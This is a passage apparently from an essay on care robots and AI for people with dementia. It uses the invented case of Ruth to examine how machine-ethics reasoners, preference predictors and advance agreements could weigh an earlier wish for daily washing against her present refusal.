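Predictions will remain hard to check even if the models improve. All these tests compare predictions with answers that a person or synthetic patient gives at about the same time. Ruth can no longer confirm what she would have wanted at 68. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers capacity may answer differently than she would have before, because the illness may have changed her. They suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity, using only data from before the loss. Such tests would be closer to real use, but they still could not verify a prediction for someone who had never considered the question.

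### Appointing an AI system to decide

A predictor informs the people who make decisions for a patient. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report, considers a more radical arrangement, in which a patient appoints a chatbot to make her medical decisions once she loses capacity. The chatbot might be a companion that has learned about her over years, or a general system not trained on her values. The essay raises concerns about bias, consent, family trust and doctors' well-being, and calls for clear law on the status of such agents.

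A general system's own defaults would influence its decisions. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) asked language models for clinical recommendations and had them score how aggressive each recommended treatment was. The models differed in how aggressive their recommendations were by default, and telling them the patient's values changed those recommendations only modestly. A patient who appointed such a system to decide for them might therefore get treatment that mostly reflects its defaults.

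Participants in workshops run by Sim and colleagues imagined several more limited roles for an agent. It could help someone work out what she wants, defend her recorded wishes when relatives quarrel, or act as her proxy only if a human approves each decision. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over time and speaks for her in conversations about her care. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, and for people in that position the alternative to a machine may be a public guardian who has never met them.

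### What an accurate prediction would settle

Suppose a program could predict with certainty what Ruth at 68 would have wanted in any situation. It would predict that she would want her carers to wash her even after she pushes the robot away. Her carers already know this because she wrote it down. They disagree about whether her wishes at 68 should govern her care at 81, and knowing more about those earlier wishes does not settle that. A second program, trained only on what Ruth has said and done since she moved into the home, might predict with equal accuracy that she would refuse. Both predictions could be correct, and someone would still have to decide which wishes to follow.

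A prediction also has less authority than a directive, because Dworkin and Rhoden both base a directive's authority on a choice the person actually made. If a model infers from Ruth's letters that she would have demanded daily washing, that does not show that she ever demanded it. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors to improve decisions about a patient's best interests, which seems a better use for them. Even then, a prediction of Ruth's old preferences would be one consideration alongside how she feels now. Earp and colleagues also say that carers should ask about an incapacitated person's current attitudes, which may deserve weight in their own right.

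People might give an accurate predictor of a patient's wishes too much weight. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, published in Bioethics Today, warns that clinicians and relatives might feel morally or legally bound to follow such a predictor, even when they thought something else would be better for the patient. The risk is greater with a care robot, because it could act on a high confidence score before anyone had a chance to disagree.

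### Evidence about washing

Hardly any of this research concerns daily care. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies of how older people's preferences change. Of the 48 preference measurements in those studies, 54% were about medical treatments, and others covered euthanasia, place of death and whether to value length or quality of life. Only four studies specifically recruited nursing home residents, and few participants were over 80. Murali and colleagues excluded nonmedical preferences. None of the accuracy figures for relatives or programs comes from asking people whether they would want a stranger or a robot to wash them.

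Predictions about washing could be more or less accurate than these figures suggest. Ruth's daughter might do better than 68%, because she has seen how her mother kept herself for decades but has probably never seen her decide whether to accept a ventilator. But people rarely discuss being washed by someone else, and what they would accept depends on details such as who washes them, when, and how warm the room is. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing models for ignoring the setting, the timing and the relationships involved, which matter even more for washing than for intensive care.

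Carers can test a patient's wishes about daily care, which they cannot do with resuscitation. For example, a carer can offer Ruth a warm flannel this afternoon and watch what she does. Her response will show what she wants at 81, but not whether she would have wanted the same at 68. Because her carers will collect more evidence about her present wishes every day, a program that simply pooled all the evidence about her would eventually give her earlier wishes almost no weight.

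## How could a robot's ethical reasoner represent an earlier wish?

To keep newer evidence from automatically outweighing Ruth's earlier wish, a designer has to store that wish separately and write a rule for using it. Researchers have been building ethical reasoners for health care since the mid-2000s. Some of these programs handle refusals in detail, but they work almost entirely from the patient's present state.

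### Scoring actions by duty

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson list two early programs on their project site, Machine Ethics. Jeremy is dated 2004, and MedEthEx, a medical program, is dated 2006. Their approach relies on prima facie duties, each of which is binding unless a more pressing duty overrides it.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give every action a score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a patient refuses her medication. Keeping quiet might score -1 for preventing harm and 1 for respecting autonomy, while telling a member of staff might score 1 and -1. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives (2, -2), so telling someone is two degrees better on preventing harm and two degrees worse on respecting autonomy. Ethicists then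 state which action is right in a number of such cases, and a program called GenEth looks for a rule that fits all their answers and is no more specific than necessary.

For medication reminders, GenEth produced a rule under which the robot notifies staff if any one of these conditions holds:

1. Notifying does at least one degree better at preventing harm.
2. Notifying does at least three degrees better at benefiting the patient.
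3. Notifying is at most one degree worse on harm, three degrees worse on benefit and one degree worse on autonomy.

If notifying staff would reduce autonomy by two degrees, as in the example, the last condition fails, and the robot notifies them only to prevent harm or secure a large benefit. Under this rule, the robot would not report a missed wash that did Ruth no harm, but it would call a nurse once her skin was at risk. This seems sensible, but what she wrote at 68 has no effect on the decision.

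Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with an imaginary robot called ETHEL. When it reminds a resident to take a medicine, he is busy talking and says he will take it later. ETHEL accepts the delay. By the next reminder, a doctor has warned that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. When he ignores the robot, it explains the problem to him and then tells a nurse. ETHEL never gives anyone medicine by force, so the most it can do about a refusal is fetch a person. The robot in Ruth's room could do the washing itself, which makes a mistake in its reasoning more serious.

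The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz put the method into a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list six actions and seven duties. The duties are to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm, maximise good, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent immobility. Part of their table gives these scores at a moment when reminding the patient is the best action:

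| Action | Honour commitments | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remind | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Warn | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Notify | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Seek task | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Warning a patient counts against her autonomy, and notifying someone else counts twice as much, presumably because it takes the decision away from her. None of the seven duties records when a wish was formed. The robot derives its scores from ten perceptions, such as "refused medication", "ignored warning" and "low battery", which also describe the present or the recent past. The duty to honour commitments comes closest to representing an earlier wish. A designer could enter Ruth's directive as a commitment to wash her daily, but a score of 1 would not show whether Ruth had asked at 68 or yesterday, or whether her daughter had asked instead.

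An eighth duty, to follow earlier wishes, would be easy to add, but GenEth could learn how to rank it only from cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, expect such agreement to emerge in many areas, because people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat them than about how they should treat one another. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, however, holds that neither the public nor philosophers agree on moral principles. People who disagree about principles often agree about cases, as the Andersons can reply, but Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo's case.

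Anderson and Anderson also say it would be unwise to let such robots operate where ethicists cannot reach a consensus. By that standard, no robot should decide Margo's case. Ethicists might agree more about washing, since even Dworkin accepted that carers could have good reasons not to enforce a directive. A robot might therefore be able to learn an eighth duty for Ruth's daily care, even if it can't learn one for life support.

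Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) later worked on a formal way for such a robot to justify its decisions. The robot could tell Ruth's daughter which duties led it to stop washing, but not that it had set aside her mother's earlier instruction, because that instruction was never among its reasons.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Pontier and Hoorn (2012) used a simpler calculation in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*. Their program multiplies an action's score on each moral goal by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Autonomy has a weight of 1, avoiding harm 0.74 and doing good 0.52. They tried it on six cases of patients refusing treatment, with verdicts from Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others*. In each case the program chose between accepting the refusal and trying again to change the patient's mind.

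One patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines. The program scores trying again to change his mind at 0.76 and accepting his refusal at about -0.8, which matches Buchanan and Brock's view. Another patient refuses the same drug because of long-standing religious beliefs. Buchanan and Brock think his refusal must be accepted, but accepting it scores only about -0.3, so the program would have tried to change his mind too. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives two extra points to any action with the maximum score for autonomy. The Andersons and a colleague had already warned that fixed weights could not fully capture how duties relate to one another.

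On an ordinary morning, Ruth resembles another of the six patients, who has heard false rumours about a drug and refuses it. His refusal is less than fully autonomous, but the program accepts it because the drug would only ease his symptoms, so little is at stake. If Ruth's skin were breaking down, her scores would be closer to those of a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy because he is convinced he isn't ill, and the program would try again. Both answers are reasonable, and the program reaches them without using a directive. Its autonomy score depends on how well considered the present refusal is, so it has no way to represent what Ruth decided at 68.

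Pontier and Hoorn also mention a strict definition of a fully autonomous decision, which excludes decisions that depend on irrational fears or on values likely to change over time. Under that definition, Ruth's directive might not be fully autonomous either.

In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues divide autonomy into two parts. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference by others, calculated as a weighted sum of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a meaningful choice that fits one's plan of life and well-considered preferences. It is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent how much information the person has, how well she can think about the decision, and how far she reflects on her values. Overall autonomy is positive autonomy multiplied by negative autonomy.

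Positive autonomy is closer to precedent autonomy than anything in the Andersons' table, because it allows for a passing wish to conflict with a person's considered values. Pontier and colleagues applied the model to Dutch medical court cases and report that it matched the judges' verdicts. In some cases, long-term positive autonomy mattered more than short-term negative autonomy, and coercion seemed justified. Their example is someone in rehab, who loses some freedom for a while in order to think more clearly afterwards. But that person will benefit from her restored autonomy. Ruth will not recover the abilities she had at 68, so precedent autonomy has to rely on her past ability to choose rather than a future one.

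Multiplying positive and negative autonomy also makes force count for less when dementia has lowered a person's scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth scores 0.5 for information, 0.4 for thinking and 0.3 for reflection, which gives her a positive autonomy of 0.06. If her negative autonomy would be 0.9 when left alone and 0.3 when washed by force, her overall autonomy would be 0.054 or 0.018, a drop of only 0.036. The drop would be about 0.44 for someone who scored 0.9 on all three abilities, and zero for someone whose thinking scored 0. This seems wrong, because a person who can't weigh a decision may still be terrified when a machine holds her arm. A designer could repair the model by counting physical integrity separately from autonomy, so that interference always counted against an action.

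The designer could include the directive in the formula by measuring positive autonomy at the time of whichever wish an action follows. Washing Ruth follows a decision she made at 68, when she might have scored 0.9 on all three abilities, which would make her positive autonomy about 0.73. Multiplying by 0.3 for the use of force gives 0.22. Leaving her alone follows a refusal with a positive autonomy of 0.06, which gives 0.054. Washing her by force now scores about four times as high as leaving her alone, and the only change is the date at which the designer measured her abilities.

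### Cases from several ethical theories

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Shengkang Chen, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and their colleagues avoid committing a robot to one moral theory. They describe a Nao robot that helps an older adult practise sorting pills. If the person gets frustrated, the robot has to choose between an honest assessment and false encouragement that might keep them practising. It looks up the most similar case in a collection based on people's opinions.

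The collection has six parts. One contains the views of ordinary adults, and the other five contain experts' judgements of what utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics would recommend. Someone chooses in advance which part the robot will use. In January and February 2020, the researchers collected answers from 100 adults online and 22 ethics experts. They indexed the cases by whether the person is doing acceptably or poorly and whether she is calm or frustrated, which gives only four possible situations. The robot picks honesty or deception at random, with probabilities taken from the survey.

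The survey does suggest that people's answers depend on what is at stake. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) compared deception in pill sorting with letting a child win at a board game. Respondents were significantly less willing to accept deception when an adult had sorted half the pills wrong than when a child had lost five games in a row. This held for ordinary adults and for every theory except social justice. The researchers left out the experts' "uncertain" answers, 22% of those about pills and 38% of those about the game, so the experts may have been less sure than the results imply. A designer could not assume that answers about pills would also apply to washing.

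This robot would treat two residents the same way if they were in the same mood and sorting pills equally well, whatever each had asked for years before. Adding an index for whether the person had earlier asked for care to continue would double the number of situations from four to eight, and adding another for whether she is refusing now would make sixteen. The researchers would have to survey people again to collect data for these situations. Another survey could be worthwhile because it would show how far each theory's recommendation depends on an earlier wish.

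The random choice would be harder to accept. If 60% of respondents thought the robot should wash Ruth over her objection, a robot choosing this way would wash her on about six mornings in ten. Choosing at random may be tolerable when the options are friendly gestures, but it would be a cruel way to decide whether to use force. Following the majority would avoid the randomness, but it would still let strangers' opinions determine Ruth's care.

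### Work since 2023

The most recent project on the Andersons' site began in 2022, and the site lists no newer robot for elder care. Other researchers have continued the work in different ways.

Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023*, propose "intelligent disobedience" for robots in care homes. The robot would deliberate about whether to follow any instruction that could have ethical consequences. This is useful when a resident asks for something dangerous. But the robot has two instructions from Ruth, and obeying either means disobeying the other.

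Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated an elder-care robot whose moral "character" its owners can tune to local standards. The method draws on virtue ethics, and the robot can depart from a rule under set conditions. Tuning the robot to a care home would let it reflect the home's general attitude to refusals, but Ruth and the woman next door might have left opposite instructions, so the robot would need a different setting for each resident. For Ruth, the designer would still have to choose between her values at 68 and at 81. The same choice arises for the "moral avatar" that *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses, a care robot that would act on its user's morality to enhance her autonomy.

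*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) asked residents, relatives and care staff, among others, what a robot should do when a resident refuses to go to a therapy session. All the groups agreed that the resident's autonomy should come before care. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide." Every group except the residents emphasised that the robot should try to motivate the person before accepting her refusal. That exception matters because residents would have to put up with the persuasion. One participant put safety first in a different situation, where care staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards.

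Dementia carers in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) wanted robots to know personal preferences, including whether someone "likes being told or asked". They did not expect a robot to replace human judgement when the risks were higher. When they wanted the robot to notify them depended on the time of day and on how disoriented the person was.

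Some newer systems use a language model to control the robot. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests such models with harmful instructions. To check the instructions, the researchers had GPT-5 label each one with the principles of medical ethics it violates, or "none". This works well for an instruction that would be wrong in almost any circumstances. But whether "Wash Ruth now" is harmless or an assault can vary from morning to morning, so the controller would need her recorded wishes and her present behaviour as well as the instruction.

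### What a stored wish would need

A bare entry such as "daily wash" would not be enough for Ruth's directive. A fuller record would need at least seven fields.

| Field | Entry for Ruth's directive | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | A wash every day, even if she later objects | Separates the instruction from a general liking for cleanliness |
| Scope | Washing by "her carers"; no mention of robots | Limits the wish to the people and methods it covers |
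| Date | When she was 68 | Shows how old the wish is and which later events might bear on it |
| Capacity when made | Presumed, since she was in good health | Shows whether she was able to make the decision |
| Reason | Not stated | Helps to decide whether a flannel, or waiting until visitors come, would be enough |
| Trigger | She needs care | Says when the wish starts to apply |
| Rule for revocation | Objecting does not count; otherwise not stated | Says what would cancel the wish |

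Ruth's trigger, as she worded it, would apply as soon as she needed help with washing, even if she could still decide for herself. The robot must therefore also have an up-to-date finding about her capacity for this decision. Her clause about later objections, recorded in the revocation field, would not bind anyone in England, so the software should not treat it as permission to ignore her. A complete record would probably also need a review or expiry date.

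The field for Ruth's reason has to allow "unknown". A language model could easily fill it with a plausible guess, such as that Ruth feared smelling bad in front of visitors. The record would then look complete, but the guess could change what the robot does, and her daughter might later read it as something Ruth had said. If the designer wants to keep the guess, the record should identify who or what made it.

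The same seven fields also help distinguish a decision from a habit. An entry for Ruth's fifty years of morning showers would have content and a rough range of dates, but no trigger or rule for revocation.

### Four ways to encode the wish

The designer has to choose how the reasoner represents Ruth's directive, because even a complete record of it does not determine how much it should count. The directive could be, for example, a fixed constraint, a strict priority, a weighted term, or a default rule with exceptions.

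A fixed constraint is a limit that the robot may never cross. According to *Building a Companion* (2026), the companion robot ElliQ can track a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, but it cannot access or manage the user's financial data, even if the user asks it to. Constraints are well suited to wishes that something should never happen. A robot could follow the instruction "Please don't ever let me eat meat" by never serving any.

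Ruth's directive requires an action, so if it were treated as a constraint, the robot would violate it whenever the hot water failed. It could also conflict with a constraint against using force, and on the morning she pushed the arm away, the robot would have no permitted action. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* favours expressing a robot's moral judgements in deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory or permissible. Deontic logic would make the conflict easy to detect, but someone would still have to decide which constraint takes priority.

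With strict priority, the designer ranks the criteria, and the robot uses a lower one only to choose between actions that do equally well on the higher ones. Wu and colleagues' robot works roughly this way, enforcing safety limits and satisfying preferences where it can. If Ruth's earlier wish ranks above her present refusal, no amount of fear can outweigh it. If her refusal ranks first, her earlier wish matters only when she has no objection. That would suit the morning when she is content by the window, since the robot would have a reason to offer her a wash but not to insist on it.

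If the earlier wish is a weighted term, like those in Pontier and Hoorn's program, it could prevail over a mild grumble and give way to real distress. But the designer has to measure fear, skin health and respect for an old decision on one scale, and nobody knows how to do that in a way that others would accept. A large enough weight on the earlier wish would also justify any amount of distress.

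A default rule specifies what the robot normally does and lists the circumstances that change it. For Ruth, the rule might be to offer a wash every day, stop if she refuses, offer again later, and call a nurse if her skin is at risk. ETHEL's treatment of the resident who delays his medicine follows a similar pattern, and so does the advice to motivate a resident and then accept her refusal. But designers will not foresee every exception, and two exceptions may apply at once.

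For daily care, a default rule with exceptions seems the best of the four, mainly because a carer can read it and spot any mistakes. It also matches the form of Ruth's document, which makes daily washing the default and removes the most obvious exception with the words "even if I later object". The designer would still have to decide whether the robot should restore that exception.

### Ruth's wash as a weighted sum

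A small calculation with invented scores shows how much depends on the weight a designer gives an earlier wish. Suppose the robot can wash Ruth now, wait and ask again, or leave her unwashed for the day. The designer scores each action for her health, her present refusal and her earlier wish. Her health and her present refusal each get a weight of 1, and her earlier wish gets a weight of *w*.

| Action | Health | Present refusal | Earlier wish | Total |
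| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wash now | 1 | -2 | 2 | 2*w* - 1 |
| Wait and ask again | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave her unwashed | -1 | 2 | -2 | 1 - 2*w* |

Waiting beats leaving her unwashed whenever *w* is above 0. Washing beats waiting when 2*w* - 1 is greater than 1, which means *w* must be above 1. If *w* is 0.9, the robot waits, and if *w* is 1.1, the robot washes her while she resists. At exactly 0, waiting ties with leaving her unwashed, and at exactly 1, it ties with washing.

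With the other numbers fixed, the choice of *w* settles the moral dispute, but the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one value over another. Someone who thinks the woman of 81 is a different person from the one who wrote the directive would set *w* at 0. Walsh and Sergeant, who treat directives as advice, would presumably set it between 0 and 1. A designer who wanted the robot to follow Dworkin's argument from autonomy would set it above 1.

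Testing the robot would not reveal the right value of *w* either. Anderson and Anderson propose an "Ethical Turing Test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers match an ethicist's. A robot with a *w* of 1.1 would pass if the ethicist agreed with Dworkin and fail if she agreed with Dresser.

The same dispute would arise with the Andersons' own robot, even though it does not add up weighted scores. It would subtract the scores for waiting from those for washing and get (1, -3, 2). Washing is one degree better for health, three degrees worse for the present refusal and two degrees better for the earlier wish. The robot would then check whether, under its learned rule, those differences make washing the better action. The result would depend on which cases the ethicists had judged and how.

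A designer can also change the result by changing a score instead of *w*. Ruth asked for a wash every day, so waiting could reasonably score -1 for her earlier wish instead of 0. The total for waiting would then be 1 - *w*, and washing would have the highest total when *w* was above two thirds. With the original scores, a robot using strict priority would never wait, because waiting does not have the highest score in any column. It would wash Ruth if health or her earlier wish came first, and leave her if her refusal came first. Waiting is probably what a good carer would do, so this counts against using strict priority for Ruth's wash.

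The same method gives a different answer when Ruth is content by the window. Since she is not refusing anything, the designer could replace the refusal column with one for comfort, scoring -1 for washing her, 0 for waiting and 1 for leaving her. The totals become 2*w*, 0 and -2*w*, so washing wins for any *w* above 0. Even slight respect for her earlier wish justifies starting a wash when only a little comfort counts against it. If she then pushed the arm away, the robot would have to return to the original table.

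### A bar on force, and counting health twice

A designer who thinks the robot should never use force, for reasons that go beyond this calculation, can remove "wash now" from the list whenever Ruth resists. The robot then has to choose between waiting and leaving her, whatever the value of *w*. The weight still affects how persistent the robot is. Suppose the score for asking again starts at 1 and falls by half a point with each further offer, because being asked repeatedly is unpleasant. With a *w* of 0.2, leaving her scores 0.6, so the robot makes one more offer and stops. With a *w* of 0.8, leaving her scores -0.6, and it makes four more. If force is barred, people who disagree about *w* are disagreeing about how often the robot should bother Ruth, which is less serious than whether it should overpower her.

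The scores for health and for the earlier wish may also overlap. Suppose Ruth asked for daily washing because her mother had suffered from painful skin infections. Washing already gets a point in the health column for protecting her skin, and it would get more points in the earlier-wish column for the same reason. If half of each earlier-wish score reflects health and the designer removes that half, the scores become 1, 0 and -1, and washing wins only when *w* is above 2. If health was her only reason, removing the overlap leaves only zeros in the earlier-wish column, and washing can never win.

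Pontier and colleagues noticed a similar overlap in their model, where positive autonomy can look like doing what is good for the patient because people who reflect on their choices tend to make healthier ones. But they argue that reflection can also lead someone to risk her health for something she values more, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion.

Rhoden would reply differently in Ruth's case. If a directive is a choice, it deserves respect because Ruth made it, whatever her reason, so counting it separately from her health is not a mistake. That is fair if the column measures only that she decided. But a designer who gives washing a high score in that column because clean skin is so important has counted her health twice. Ruth did not write down her reason, so her daughter may be the only person who can say whether health was part of it.

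## What can a person settle in advance about care by a robot?

Ruth asked "her carers" to wash her but did not say whether a machine could be one of them. If she had expected robots in care homes, she could have written down whether one could touch her, what it could record and whom it should tell if she refused it. Several groups have proposed ways for people to settle such matters beforehand. The most detailed scheme is for people without dementia, and some of it stops working once a person can no longer take part.

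### The ACCOMPANY agreement

ACCOMPANY was a three-year European project, begun in 2011, to develop a robot companion for older people living at home. Its robot, the Care-O-bot, was meant to fetch and carry, give reminders and connect its user to the internet through a tablet. The project's ethicists, Draper and Sorell (2014), in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, list six values that should guide such a robot:

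- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them
- independence, or acting on those goals without other people's permission, help or money
- enablement, or having the means to reach one's goals, which can include regaining a lost skill
- safety, or being able to avoid pain and harm easily
- privacy, or being able to live as one chooses without anyone watching
- social connectedness, or regular contact with friends and family and safe ways to meet strangers

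Draper and Sorell put autonomy first, with safety from serious harm close behind. Autonomous people may make irrational and even immoral choices within the law. To judge a restriction on an older person, Draper and Sorell ask whether the same restriction could be justified to an autonomous middle-aged adult.

The project then put four invented cases to groups of older people, informal carers and professional carers.

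| Householder | The conflict | How participants tended to respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marie, 78, has leg ulcers | The robot urges her to walk, but walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling | Persuading her is fine, but the robot must not force painful movement |
| Frank, 89, talks about fishing with one old friend | His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, and he says he is too old for new friends | Coax him to try it for a while, though a person should do the coaxing |
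| Nina, 70, has been irritable since a stroke | The robot withholds help until she says please | The robot should do what she asks, however rude she is |
| Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays online poker | He doesn't want the robot to alert his family whenever he falls, and they want it to block the poker site | Give him time to get up, then call for help whatever he says; he may gamble, but not through the robot |

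Participants mostly sided with householders who had mental capacity. When they were unsure or wanted to make an exception, they often appealed to the robot's role. They treated it as a carer when Louis was on the floor, because no human carer would stand by and watch, but as a servant or a mere machine when Nina shouted at it. Draper and Sorell noticed that people chose whichever role supported the conclusion they wanted. A designer therefore couldn't settle these conflicts by deciding whether the robot is a carer or a servant.

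Some participants assumed instead that the householder would have agreed to certain terms before the robot arrived. Draper and Sorell had independently had the same idea, and they suggest how a council, housing body or health authority could make such an agreement with a user:

1. The authority explains why it is offering the robot, for example to help her live independently.
2. Someone tells her what the robot can do, ideally face to face, and asks which functions would be useful to her.
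3. She learns how she can refuse to cooperate with the robot, or stop cooperating later.
4. She lives with the robot for a trial period, and perhaps also has a trial period without it.
5. She and the authority settle what data the robot keeps and who receives it. She can normally veto sharing with particular people or groups.
6. If she fails to cooperate often enough to pass an agreed threshold, the authority holds an interview with her about removing the robot.

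At the interview, she can see and discuss the evidence. She might decide to cooperate more fully, reconsider living alone, or show that the original agreement was flawed.

Draper and Sorell suggest that the options to withdraw might start only after the trial period, so that the person first finds out how useful the robot can be. That may be tolerable if the robot suggests a walk to the window. But if the robot washes her, she would have no option to withdraw when she knows it least, and the first wash could well be the most frightening.

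### Removal instead of compulsion

Draper and Sorell say that neither the robot nor anyone else should compel a person to work with it if she really does not want to. The authority may, however, take the robot away and give it to somebody else. She would then lose its other functions too, so she may put up with reminders she dislikes to keep the help with fetching. Draper and Sorell think this does not amount to coercion if the goals are reasonable and she understood them beforehand. They compare it to accepting a car on condition that she gives the neighbours lifts. The comparison is less convincing if she cannot stay in her own home without the robot, because she could then lose her home as well by refusing its reminders.

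Within these limits, they give an earlier agreement considerable authority. If someone accepted a robot on the understanding that it would help her do things for herself, it may decline to fetch her a drink on a day when she would rather stay in her chair. "The autonomously agreed contract trumps the lazy autonomous choice of the moment," they write. Their main reason is fairness to other people, although the position resembles precedent autonomy. If she lets her abilities decline, taxpayers or relatives may have to meet the needs that result. The case also differs from precedent autonomy because she keeps her capacity throughout, so she can renegotiate the agreement or give up the robot.

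Draper and Sorell go further on rehabilitation. Physiotherapy often hurts, and a physiotherapist may be quite forceful with a patient who has agreed to both the aim and the method. They say that if a person could have refused the robot, and understood what it would do, it "may not be wrong" for the robot to take control when she resists. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that nobody should compel her. They add that users will probably always have some power of veto, and that patients can stop existing machines that exercise their limbs. Perhaps they mean that a robot may push someone hard as long as she can still end the session, but the passage could also support letting the robot override her.

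Neither reading would justify washing Ruth by force. A stroke patient can weigh today's pain against walking again, and may regain a lost ability. Ruth can't make that comparison, and a wash restores no ability. Draper and Sorell also designed their framework for older people without cognitive impairment. They say that coercion cannot wrong people who lack capacity in the same way, because it does not undermine their autonomy. In a footnote, they add that force can still hurt and distress such people, and can make them afraid of services meant to help them. So even if Ruth's push were not an exercise of autonomy, Draper and Sorell would still have reasons to want the robot to stop.

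The last step of the agreement fails for Ruth, because at 81 she could not look through a log of refused washes and decide what to do about it. She could have planned for that at 68 by asking, for example, that her daughter attend the interview in her place and that the home withdraw the robot if Ruth refused it five times in a fortnight. That would have fitted her directive well, since she wanted to be clean and did not ask for a machine to wash her. The agreement would also need to guarantee that a person could wash her instead, because a home that bought the robot when it was short of staff might have nobody to send.

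### Directives for assistive technology

Other researchers have asked what people with dementia could decide in advance. For *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 doctors, researchers and other professionals in Switzerland, Italy and Germany. Most favoured advance directives about this technology, which includes robots, wearable trackers and sensors in the home. One participant said that a healthy person could decide now whether he would want to be found if he later got lost in the forest. The researchers did not interview anyone with dementia, so the study does not show whether the people who would write these directives want them.

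The interviewees also thought that a person could withdraw her earlier consent after losing capacity, by saying so or by showing distress. They suggested that carers watch continuously for agitation or discomfort and use the person's best interests to decide whether the consent still holds. One worried that a robot might fail to notice that a person disliked it.

Under this proposal, a directive permits carers to start using a device when the person can no longer consent to it, and her later distress can end that permission. Ruth's clause about objections would instead keep the permission in force, because she wanted her carers to continue even after she had shown that she disliked what they were doing.

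However, distress is an unreliable signal. Palmdorf and Nadolny, in *Ethical Challenges by Using Assistive Technologies in Dementia Home Care* (2019), write that people with dementia may be unable to communicate fear or stress clearly, and that something unrelated to a device may trigger their behaviour. Ruth's carers might take a robot away when toothache was causing her distress, or keep one that terrified her because she sat still. The first mistake is usually less serious, since they can offer the robot again next week.

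Palmdorf and Nadolny propose discussing technology as part of advance care planning. A healthcare professional would go through possible situations with the person and her relatives while she can still take part. For example, she might choose between a GPS tracker that sends her location only in an emergency and one that sends it all the time. She could also say who may see the data. The discussion should allow for a later move to a nursing home.

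A recorded answer about tracking would help because relatives tend to put safety first. They may reason that a person with dementia will soon forget she is wearing a tracker, or they may hide one in her shoe. Palmdorf and Nadolny also cite a study by Landau and colleagues in which few caregivers would give a person with dementia more freedom because she wore a tracker. Someone who agreed to tracking so that she could keep walking alone might therefore lose her privacy and still not be allowed out, so she should write in her plan what she expects in return for being tracked.

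PARO, a robot that looks and behaves like a baby seal, raises a different question. Therapists use it to calm people with dementia, and its effect depends partly on people responding to it as they would to an animal. Those who recognise it as a robot accept it less. If Ruth had discussed PARO at 68, she would have known it was a machine and could have said whether she minded one day believing it was alive. She could probably have answered that more reliably than she could have predicted whether she would enjoy stroking it, because she already knew how she felt about being deceived.

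Palmdorf and Nadolny accept that their proposal has limits. Doctors often diagnose dementia late, partly because people are ashamed of it, and by then a person may already have trouble saying what she wants. A plan also can't cover a device that nobody has invented yet or a later change of mind. They add that what a person wants from a technology may become clear only when she encounters it, and even then others may find it hard to interpret.

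For new devices, they would fall back on the needs and values recorded in her plan. That helps, but one value can support opposite decisions. If Ruth had written that she hated strangers seeing her undressed, that would be a reason to let a robot wash her, but a reason against it if the robot sent video to a control room where a technician could watch.

### When a person can no longer use the machine

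Even a robot that suits someone well may stop being enough for her. London and colleagues (2026) use the term "agency transfer point" for the moment when a person can no longer perform an important task and someone else must take responsibility for it. AI systems might help older people with cognitive decline avoid these points, although London and colleagues say that safe and effective systems do not exist yet. They warn that the transfer points will return if the person declines further, and that this has received little attention.

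Suppose Ruth begins to forget her pills at 74. Without a device, her daughter would take charge of them, and Ruth could tell her how she wanted it done. Instead, an AI system reminds her, checks that she has taken each pill and orders more. She manages for another four years and then stops understanding the reminders. Her daughter now has to take over at short notice, perhaps without having known that anything was wrong. The extra years of looking after herself may well be worth this, but Ruth is less able at 78 to say who should help her, or how, than she was at 74.

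London and colleagues consider a policy that would require older adults to plan for this as a condition of using the system. Ruth would then have to say who should take over her pills, and perhaps what should prompt the change. She would be planning for a particular task she already found difficult, which is easier than imagining the whole of a future illness.

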